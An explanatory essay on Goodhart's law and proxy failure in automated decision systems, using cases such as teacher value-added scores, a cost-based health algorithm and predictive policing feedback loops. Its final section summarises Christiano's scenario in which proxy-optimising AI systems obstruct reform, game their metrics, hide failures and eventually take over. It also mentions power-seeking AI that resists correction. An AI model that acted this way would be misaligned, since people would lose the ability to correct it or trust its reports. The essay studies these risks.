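# Goodhart's Law in Automated Decision Systems: Does Severe Harm Require General Intelligence?

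## What proxy failure is and what the question asks

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to exam results, hospital waiting times, citation counts and clicks. In each case, somebody has a *goal*, which is what they want a system to achieve. Goals are often hard to measure, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, a health service that wants to help the patients in greatest need might use how much each patient cost last year as a proxy for need. *Proxy failure* occurs when relying on the proxy, or increasing it, stops serving the goal or damages it.

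Automated decision systems are software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or resources. They range from fixed rules that a clerk could apply with a calculator to models that learn from millions of records. They depend heavily on proxies because a program can act only on what somebody has turned into data. The question is whether this reliance can cause severe harm when no system involved is generally intelligent or rapidly improving itself. People who disagree are often answering different questions, because "severe", "require" and "proxy failure" each have more than one meaning.

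### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether an equation containing incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people and firms would hold (the demand for money). Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable in 1970, both for narrow money and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used his findings as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending, which ended in 1971.

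Within a couple of years the equation for broad money broke down. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied, and *A transactions demand for money*, a later Bank of England article, describes how the older equations failed to forecast in the years after September 1971. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. Some well-placed borrowers could then arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back, which increased the money stock without financing any spending.

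He also noticed that equations of this type performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which published the proceedings, credits that paper with the first reference to Goodhart's law. In its usual form, the law holds that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it as a means of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularity is real but depends on the institutions in force while the data accumulated, so it can hold for years and still fail once somebody tries to use it for control.

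The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a parallel conclusion about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. Campbell's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes alongside Goodhart's, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process that it monitors. Goodhart was describing how a measure stops being useful, and Campbell added that the measured activity, such as teaching or policing, can get worse too, which matters a good deal for any question about harm.

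Most people today quote the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry from an open-scholarship project, connects her sentence to examination performance. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence and also stronger, because Goodhart said only that a regularity *tends* to collapse. Even the weaker claim may go too far. Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated it for effect, and in Goodhart's own case the runaway growth of broad money still came before a surge in inflation, so the discredited measure kept some of its value.

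### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and therefore accepts only states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple way to increase the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly anyone or anything selects or changes outcomes so that they score well on the proxy. They describe four ways the proxy and the goal can diverge.

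*Regressional* failure comes from measurement error. The basketball players with the best shooting records in a season are mostly good, but most of them have also been lucky. A coach who signs players based on those records will usually see them shoot worse the next season, because their luck won't carry over.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the goal value G and the error E be independent, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy be their sum, M = G + E. Suppose that an item scores 3. Since G and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither has a better claim than the other to the credit for the score, and each accounts on average for half of it. The expected goal value is therefore 1.5. Stanford's *Regression to the mean*, a set of notes on sports statistics, gives the general rule,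 in which the best estimate is a weighted average of the population mean and the observed score:

expected G = (ν/τ² + m/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Here m is the score, ν and τ² are the mean and variance of the true values, and σ² is the variance of the error. With a mean of 0 and both variances at 1, a score of 3 again gives 1.5. With a noisier proxy whose error variance is 4, the same score gives only 0.6.

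Selecting the highest scorer still makes sense under this calculation. The online essay *How much do you believe your results* uses the same set-up for a puzzle about two thousand randomised trials, each testing a different intervention. The intervention with the best result is still the best bet, although its expected quality is only half of what its trial showed. On these assumptions, the winner of two thousand trials would have an expected quality of roughly 2.4, and the winner of twenty thousand roughly 2.8. Stronger selection therefore raises the expected true quality, but by less than it raises the measured result. This can fail when extreme errors are far more common than in the bell curve assumed here. Regressional failure is the mildest kind when it occurs alone, though Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental because nobody can avoid it while the proxy is inexact.

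In *extremal* failure, selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather but may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A reading at the top of the dial can therefore go with much more damage than records of milder storms would suggest. In this example, conditions change beyond a boundary. In other cases, the relationship was always more complicated, and a simple formula fitted well enough only because nobody had yet collected data from the extremes.

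*Causal* failure arises when somebody acts on the proxy and the action doesn't affect the goal. Steele gives the example of a government that correctly notices that births rise a year or so after wedding ring sales do. If the government then restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation will vanish. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure doesn't require ignorance, since a planner who understands the wind at a site perfectly may still spoil the forecast by building so many windmills there that they slow the wind down.

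The fourth kind, *adversarial* failure, involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard story, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The scheme ended with more cobras than before. The authorities created this incentive themselves, but an adversary can also act without one if they know which measure the regulator will select on and can make their own interests correlate with it.

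The four often occur together, and Goodhart's own case does not fit neatly into one of them. Lifting the controls changed how broad money related to incomes, which looks causal. The borrowers who took loans in order to deposit the money were exploiting a gap in interest rates, which looks a little like what the cobra breeders did. But nobody was paying the borrowers to inflate the money supply, and they were not trying to fool the Bank.

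A proxy can break without causing harm. If a teacher alters a set of grades, they become useless as a record of learning, but the pupils know as much as they did before. Harm starts when someone relies on the false grades, for instance to decide who gets extra help, or when effort shifts from teaching to raising the grades.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong because someone pushed

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure does not fit this definition. A scout who picks basketball players by height alone will miss the best ones, because height is an imperfect guide to skill. But height was just as imperfect a guide before the scout used it, so the relationship has not collapsed. On this view, the disappointing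 result comes only from error that was always in the measure, and the name Goodhart should be kept for cases where something further goes wrong.

The distinction between proxies that are wrong from the start and proxies that go wrong because people try to influence them has practical consequences. If a health service ranks patients by past spending, patients who rarely saw a doctor because they could not get to one will have cost little. The ranking will put them near the bottom on its first day of use, before anyone has tried to influence it. Exam results, by contrast, may begin as a decent measure and go wrong once a school devotes its lessons to exam technique. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) likewise treats choosing metrics closer to the true goal as a separate problem from how metrics behave in use.

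Proxy failure includes both proxies that were wrong from the start and proxies that fail under pressure, whereas Goodhart's law in the strict sense concerns only the second kind. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the number would have misled people even if they had only observed it and not used it as a target. Checking a modest sample against the goal will usually expose a proxy that was wrong from the start, if someone thinks to do it. But a proxy that fails under pressure can be accurate when first checked and go bad a year later, so someone has to keep checking, preferably against information that nobody has a motive to distort.

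The distinction also affects what a piece of evidence can prove. A harmful system that used a bad proxy from its first day shows that careless measurement can hurt people, but it is very little evidence of what happens when a more powerful optimiser pursues a fairly good measure. Similarly, the argument that capable AI makes proxy failure worse is mostly about optimisation pressure, so it applies much less to a proxy that was bad from the start. Many real systems will have both faults. For example, the health service's ranking, already flawed, could get worse if clinics learned to run up costs to move their patients up the list. It is therefore often useful to ask how much of the damage each fault did in a particular case.

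### Narrow systems, general intelligence and self-improvement

A *narrow system* does one kind of task and does not plan across domains. Examples include credit-scoring systems, programs that flag benefit claims for investigation, and models that rank videos. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks that people can. *Rapid self-improvement* means AI raising its own capability so fast that people cannot respond between steps. A system could have general intelligence without rapid self-improvement if it matched people at most tasks but improved only as fast as its engineers improved it. Much software falls between narrow and general. A chatbot that writes programs and books travel is not narrow in this sense, but people disagree about whether it is general, so evidence from such systems bears on the question less clearly than evidence from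 a benefits algorithm.

The question is whether the artificial part of a system has to be generally intelligent to cause severe harm. These definitions therefore apply only to machines, since people are generally intelligent and are always involved somewhere. In the cobra story, the bounty was a fixed rule with no intelligence, and the breeders worked out how to exploit it. If their intelligence counted, almost every harm in human history would have required general intelligence, and the question would be pointless.

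Proxy failure does not in itself require general intelligence. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, another forum post, classifies regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation, which can occur without an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant say their whole family of failures occurs in any algorithmic system used for optimisation and in many purely human systems. These points do not settle how severe the consequences can be.

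### What "require" could mean

The claim that severe harm from proxies requires general intelligence may mean that harm of that severity cannot happen without it. A weaker claim is that narrow systems can do serious damage, but general intelligence would make the damage worse or more frequent. A third possibility is that general intelligence makes no difference, because the damage depends on other things, such as how many people a decision affects and whether they can appeal.

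The claims of necessity and aggravation need different evidence. A single well-documented case of severe harm from a narrow system is enough to refute the claim of necessity, at least for harm of that severity. Such a case can't test the claim of aggravation, because that requires comparing more and less capable systems that optimize the same proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and that AI raises the stakes by adding to that power. Their claim is about optimisation power, which is different from general intelligence. A program with no understanding of headlines can apply enormous pressure to a proxy by testing ten million variants of a headline and keeping the ones that attract clicks.

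### Three levels of harm

The smallest in scale of the three is severe harm to many identifiable people. Suppose a benefits agency's software mistakes irregular earnings for fraud and sends ten thousand families demands for money they do not owe. Some of them lose their homes. The harm is severe, and an investigator could in principle list the victims by name.

The next level of harm is damage to a whole society that the society can still repair. If all of a country's banks rely on the same risk score, they may lend too much to borrowers who score well, fail together and cause a long recession. Nobody could say exactly which job losses the score caused. But elections, courts and regulators would still work, people could argue about what went wrong, and the country would recover after some years.

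The gravest level is permanent loss of people's control over their future. For example, automated systems might run most companies, the courts and the police, each keeping its own figures high, while the people who see life getting worse can no longer change course. A situation that nobody can reverse, even those who see that it is bad, is called *lock-in*. Permanence distinguishes this level more than the number of casualties does. People recover from recessions, even though a recession might cause more suffering in its first ten years than the early stages of such a takeover.

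Evidence about one level does not automatically apply to another. Ten thousand wrongly accused families are a reason to take bad proxies seriously, but the claim that a society could become unable to correct itself needs a separate argument for why the usual means of correction would stop working.

### Four views

One view is that simple systems are enough to do severe harm, because an institution can apply even a crude rule to a great many people who can't easily contest the result. A second is that many proxy-driven systems could together gradually take control away from people, as in a scenario that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described. A third is that catastrophe requires general, power-seeking AI, meaning a system that acquires resources or influence, or resists correction, because doing so helps with some other objective. The most optimistic view is that people notice bad proxies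 and replace them before the damage becomes lasting.

These views conflict less directly than one might expect. The view that simple systems are enough to cause severe harm is mainly about identifiable victims and repairable damage, while the view that catastrophe requires general AI is about permanent loss of control, so a person can consistently hold both. Even the optimists can grant that a benefits agency may ruin thousands of families before anyone stops it. The hard disagreement is over whether ordinary proxy failures could ever add up to something irreversible without a power-seeking system, and whether people would step in while they still could.

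## The view that simple systems are enough to do severe harm

People who hold this view look first at what an organisation chose to measure, how many people it applied the measure to, and what those people could do about a wrong result. They pay much less attention to how sophisticated the software is. Software that understands nothing can still lead a school district to dismiss a good teacher because of a regression equation, or a hospital to overlook very sick patients because it sorted them by cost.

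Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that reliance on metrics is an old problem that AI makes worse, because most current AI methods work by optimising a metric. They list manipulation, gaming and neglect of the long term among the results, and recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Thomas contrasted the number of students someone has taught with what those students understood. The argument slightly weakens the purest form of the view, since a method that is better at optimising a bad metric should do more damage. But someone can accept that and still think that ordinary methods optimise bad metrics well enough to hurt people badly.

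### Measuring what nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow tools from psychology, education and political science. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, using a *measurement model*, a set of assumptions about how the two are connected. The simplest model treats one observable quantity as the construct, such as using income to measure socioeconomic status. A wealthy artist who earns very little then counts as badly off. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness result directly from such mismatches between the construct and its measurement, which engineers miss because they treat the two as the same.

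One of their examples is the value-added model, which many US school districts use to score teachers. In a widely used version, a pupil's test score is

y = μ + Σ wτ + error

Here μ is the state or district average for that subject, grade and year, τ is the effect of each teacher the pupil has had so far, and w is each teacher's share of the pupil's teaching time. The model assumes that a teacher is average until test results raise or lower the estimate. Anything else that affects a pupil's marks, such as an illness or a move to a new home, is included only in the error term.

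Jacobs and Wallach propose checking measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is *reliable* if a person gets much the same score at different times when nothing about them has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Validity* is the degree to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measures of the intended concept, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

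COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates several kinds of validity. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The scores have *face validity* because they mostly look plausible. They fall short on *content validity* because arrests leave out crimes that never led to one and include arrests of innocent people. *Convergent validity* means agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. A careless check of this would mislead, because COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other risk tools, which also count arrests. *Hypothesis validity* means that the scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct, and *consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

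The harm done by value-added scores depends heavily on how institutions use them. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Districts have used such scores to decide which teachers keep their jobs, often without giving them any way to contest the result. A district that responded to a low score by visiting the classroom would have done far less damage with the same equation. Schools also manipulated their scores and taught to the test, which further distorted a measure that was already doubtful.

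Organisations often choose such measures because the data are already available. Manheim cites the h-index, a measure of a scientist's contribution that the physicist J. E. Hirsch calculated from citation counts. It appealed largely because anyone could look up the inputs in a database. Research on AI evaluation now uses the same tests of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that judge other models' output, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea of validity to the evaluation of AI agents.

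### Cost in place of need

The health service that ranks patients by past spending has a real counterpart in the United States. Health systems there run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and commercial software picks out candidates by predicting how much their care will cost. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on research into one such product, puts the product's reach at 70 million US patients a year and gives an estimate of 150 to 200 million for the whole market.

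Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had signs of uncontrolled illness. Patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill if the score measured need, but the software was predicting cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs because access to care is unequal.

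A more capable model would not have helped. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees a doctor whenever she needs to, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get to the clinic half the time, so his care costs $6,000. A program that predicts cost perfectly will rank him alongside people who are half as ill. More data and a better learning method would make that ranking more exact but no fairer.

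Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Jacobs and Wallach use the case to illustrate two further aspects of validity. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not capture some other construct. The cost score lacked it because the score also captured access to care. *Predictive validity* means that a measure predicts related facts not included in the model. The cost score lacked this too, because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

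The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth, the company confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a different prediction target. The new target combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced bias by 86%, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. On either figure, most of the bias disappeared when the team changed what the algorithm predicted, which is direct evidence that the proxy was to blame.

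The study is the best single piece of evidence for the view, but it has limits. Its percentages describe who would qualify for help. Estimating how many people became sicker or died would also require knowing how much the programme benefits those who get in. The proxy was wrong from the start, so the study does not test the effect of optimisation pressure. The manufacturer also cooperated once outsiders had shown it the problem, which optimists could fairly cite as evidence for their view.

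### Accuracy as a stand-in for a good decision

Accurate prediction can itself be a proxy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) coined the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. COMPAS is one such system, and a model that ranks job applicants by how long they are likely to stay would be another. Vendors sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages to test their thesis that the systems fail by these standards. They found recurring flaws that better technology can't easily fix.

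They conclude that people should treat any application of predictive optimisation as illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, the team's account for a wider audience, offers a rubric of 27 questions based on seven critiques. Campaigners can use it to challenge a system, and developers can use it to check their own.

A forecast describes what happens under existing practice, but a decision based on it may change that practice. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia, where an apparently accurate prediction of low risk can mislead the staff who decide which patients to treat first. Suppose doctors have always given intensive care to pneumonia patients with some dangerous second illness, so most of them have survived. A model trained on the records will class these patients as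 low risk. If the hospital then sends them home, they lose the treatment that kept them alive. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for this reason that organisations should evaluate the effect of introducing the whole system instead of focusing on isolated prediction tasks.

One objection to Wang and colleagues is that somebody will make these decisions anyway. Judges and triage nurses also rely on proxies, often without being able to say which ones. The manufacturer of the cost score could look for bias by rerunning its software on three million patients, but nobody can do that with a nurse's intuition. A presumption against prediction therefore needs evidence about the alternative in each setting. Still, much of the case that simple systems are enough to do severe harm rests on scale, because an error in a widely used product affects patients in every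 health system that relies on it, while a biased nurse affects the patients on one ward.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The proxies discussed so far were mostly bad from the start. But a very simple model can also come under strong optimisation pressure, even if it does no searching or planning itself. The pressure may come from an organisation repeatedly acting on the model's predictions, recording what happens and feeding the results back into the model.

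*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines feedback loops in software that decides where to send police. Its main example is PredPol, a product that Los Angeles and other US cities were using. PredPol assumes that crimes set off further crimes nearby, much as earthquakes set off aftershocks, and it forecasts only from past recorded incidents. It therefore predicts where police will record incidents, which may differ from where crimes occur.

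The researchers reduced the problem to one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and the mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime occurs. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. Another ball of the same colour goes into the urn only if the officer discovers a crime there.

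If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has an average of 60%. Years of patrols won't reliably move the system towards the correct share of 50%, because the neighbourhood with more balls gets more visits, and those visits add more balls.

Now suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in neighbourhood A and 20% of the time in neighbourhood B. Ensign and colleagues define effective policing as sending officers in proportion to crime, so B should get two thirds of the patrols. In the table, the urn starts with ten balls for each neighbourhood and is updated after every hundred visits, using the average number of discoveries.

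| Visits so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 57% |
| 200 | 19.3 | 31.4 | 62% |
| 300 | 23.1 | 43.8 | 65% |
| 400 | 26.5 | 56.9 | 68% |
| 500 | 29.7 | 70.6 | 70% |

B's share passes the correct value of two thirds somewhere between the 300th and the 400th visit and keeps rising. When B gets two thirds of the patrols, it has twice as many visits as A, and each visit is twice as likely to uncover a crime. B therefore gains four new balls for every one that A gains, although it has only twice as much crime. The number of balls depends on where patrols are sent as well as on how much crime there is.

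Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, even when the two rates are as close as 10% and 11%. But at those rates, B's share takes more than 13,000 visits to reach 60%, or about 37 years at one visit a day. This figure comes from the same kind of average calculation, starting with ten balls of each colour and updating after every visit. A system that discards old incidents moves faster, because each new discovery makes up more of the data it keeps.

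The researchers also ran the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the runner-up with 379. Their estimated daily incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first neighbourhood. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent there moved towards 100%.

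Crime reports from residents weaken the effect, because they come in whether or not an officer is present, but they don't remove it. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight in the table's example, the researchers' formula gives B a long-run share of about 73%, still above the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues propose that if 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the department should discard 90% of the incidents officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations of both the urn and PredPol, this brought the forecasts back to around the correct rates. The correction depends on recorded incidents tracking true crime rates, which they call a generous assumption. Their result also covers only where patrols go, so further evidence is needed to estimate how much harm the extra stops and arrests would do to residents.

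### People who respond to the score

Pressure can also come from the people a system scores. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors modelled this in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*. In their model, an institution announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person can then change the features the rule uses. Someone with features x changes them to x′ if the benefit of a better decision is greater than the cost of the change, c(x, x′). The institution tries to find a rule that still sorts people correctly after they have responded to it.

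Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 70. A loan is worth 10 units to an applicant, and raising the score by one point costs 1 unit without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 will raise their score to 70, so the lender can't tell a 61 from a 70. If the lender raises the cutoff to 80, only applicants with a true score above 70 will find the effort worthwhile, and the lender will again approve the right people. But someone with a true score of 71 now has to spend 9 units raising her score to get a loan that the lender always meant to give her.

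The rule in this example is a single threshold, and all the ingenuity comes from the applicants. The example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that raising a score does not make an applicant a safer borrower. If applicants raised their scores by paying off debts, and this made them safer borrowers, the incentive would work as intended. The second is that raising a score is equally hard for everyone. If richer applicants can do it more easily, perhaps by hiring an adviser, the higher threshold will exclude some reliable poor applicants and admit some unreliable rich ones.

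In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors described a more general problem called *performative prediction*, in which acting on a prediction changes what the model is trying to predict, whether or not anyone is gaming the system. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

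A stable model can be both accurate and harmful. Suppose that 6% of borrowers in a district would default at a lender's lowest interest rate. The lender charges more interest for each percentage point of default it predicts, which pushes another 0.5% of borrowers into default. It starts by predicting 6% and observes 9%. It retrains, predicts 9% and observes 10.5%, then 11.25%, and so on until the figures settle at 12%. The prediction is now exactly right, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest rate. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong. If each predicted point caused more than one extra point of default, the figures would keep climbing until most borrowers had defaulted.

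*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that building these effects into the model to make it more accurate often leads to undesirable results. For instance, an employment office could make its forecasts of long-term unemployment more accurate by withholding help from the people it expects to stay unemployed.

### Rats, peacocks and the general claim

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest version of the argument. It claims that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system, including biological ones, even if nobody in the system intends it. The rats in the title come from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Residents began to leave tailless rats alive, perhaps so they would breed, and some people farmed rats for the money.

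In the paper's terminology, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The officials in Hanoi were a regulator, and the rat catchers were agents. Peahens are also regulators when they choose peacocks by their tails. Another example concerns pregnancy in primates. Mothers' bodies once used the level of a certain hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a substance that mimics the hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Several rounds of escalation appear to have followed, and embryos now produce enormous amounts of the substance. This happened without planning or intelligence on either side.

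John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions:

- The regulator gives feedback based on the proxy, and this feedback has consequences for the agents.
- The system is complex enough to contain many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

The first condition gives agents a reason to raise the proxy, or selects those that happen to score higher on it. The second makes it likely that agents can raise the proxy in some way that doesn't advance the goal, and doing so often seems to take less effort. The authors expect the problem to get worse as systems become more complex, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. The earlier *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes the related claim that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the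 competitors.

A regulator can't just drop the proxy and pursue the goal directly. John and colleagues point out that a regulator usually can't observe the goal, can't foresee every consequence of what agents do, and has to rank its options, which pushes it towards a single number. Every large organisation faces these problems, whether or not it uses computers.

Pressure towards failure does not guarantee failure, however, because some proxies are too closely tied to the goal to fake, and sometimes a regulator suffers from its own mistakes. In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, co-author Oliver Braganza gives the example of a firm whose faulty performance indicators lead it to make unusable products. Such a firm would not survive in a competitive market, and its managers know this. John and colleagues add that where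 regulators face few constraints, as in some human institutions, proxy failure may be persistent and far-reaching. This is probably the most useful part of their account for people who worry about simple systems, because a benefits agency that wrongly accuses thousands of claimants does not go bankrupt, and the claimants can't take their business elsewhere.

The journal published twenty commentaries alongside the article, and the most damaging objection in them concerns the word "goal". One commentator argues that describing physiology, ecology and economics in a single vocabulary of goals and agents is misleading, and that the article therefore lacks the fully general account it promises. John and colleagues acknowledge using such language as a convenient shorthand. But someone has to specify the goal before anyone can say that a proxy has failed to serve it, and for peahens the biologist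 does this. If observers are free to choose the goal, they can find proxy failure almost anywhere.

The same difficulty arises with human institutions. Another commentator denies that the count of dead rats in Hanoi was a faulty proxy, and describes it as one of a range of exploitative colonial practices. The American health programmes are a clearer case, because their stated aim was to help the patients with the greatest needs, and ranking patients by cost failed by that standard. But an agency that says it wants fairness may really want to spend less, and a measure that wrongly turns people away would serve that aim. The harm to those people is just as severe, but replacing the measure won't help them much if the same officials choose the next one.

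## The view that many proxy-driven systems could together take control away from people

An agency that has chosen a bad measure can choose a better one if its officials want to. People who hold this view think officials could lose that ability once many automated systems each pursue their own measure, because the other systems would obstruct any attempt to change one measure. A society could then permanently lose control over its direction without any single system seizing power.

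### Getting what can be measured

Much of the later discussion goes back to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms everybody. Part I of his post describes a slower decline that begins when machines become very good at raising measurable quantities, and Part II describes systems that seek influence for themselves.

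Part I starts from the fact that some goals are easier to pursue than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and repeat whatever works, or build a model of how Bob behaves and search it for the best approach. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can learn to do it by trial and error. A campaign that polls voters every day gets about 1,460 rounds of feedback in four years. Voters learn whether Alice was a good choice at most once, when her term is over, and they will probably still disagree about it.

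Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

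Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. It can try an enormous number of strategies and search a vast range of possible actions, but this helps less when no quick result shows whether an attempt has worked. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen that tendency.

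People then build proxies so that they can apply this power to things they care about. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make citizens report feeling safer, companies pursue profit, and legislators try to look as though they are solving problems. Over time, the proxies stop matching the goals. The police improve their figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to change the world with their profits, but their advisers only convince them that they have.

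At first, people can repair the damage as long as somebody understands what went wrong. For example, a city that discovers its police force has been discouraging complaints can commission an independent survey of residents instead of counting complaints. Once the systems become too complicated to understand, people have to hand the repairs to machines that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target of their own. Large reforms eventually meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

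The early steps need little defence, since schools and police forces were pursuing numerical targets long before machine learning. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that repair eventually fails, which Christiano asserts more than he argues for. In the comments, Rohin Shah replied that Part I seems to assume human reasoning will stay as powerful as it is now, although people could use capable AI to reason better. Jan Kulveit, who later developed his own account of how people could lose control, suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and a detailed understanding of the world. If so, a good set of proxies could represent much of what people care about.

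Tobias Baumann asked why more powerful AI should make such an old problem worse, since general intelligence should also make it possible to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI does not have to be better at easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. Baumann's question suggests that generality could reduce proxy failure as well as worsen it. A system that understands what the city wanted from its police, and is trying to provide it, has less need of a complaint count.

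### What Christiano expected, and when

Christiano's post presents its problems as the most important ones *if* people fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. When the commenter Wei Dai listed other ways that AI could go badly, Christiano repeated that he was only trying to clarify what such a failure would look like. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part I therefore describes one kind of failure, and quoting it as his forecast would be a mistake.

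Christiano also had a much shorter decline in mind than most readers would suppose. Carl Shulman complained that the post obscured the story's ending, in which AI systems control military force that people cannot overcome. Christiano replied that he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the *singularity*, a term for a period of extremely rapid, AI-driven progress. He conceded that Part I was misleading in that sense. If by 2050 machines have built a structure around the sun to collect its energy, he wrote, it is unclear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought a robot takeover might follow roughly a year after things went badly wrong.

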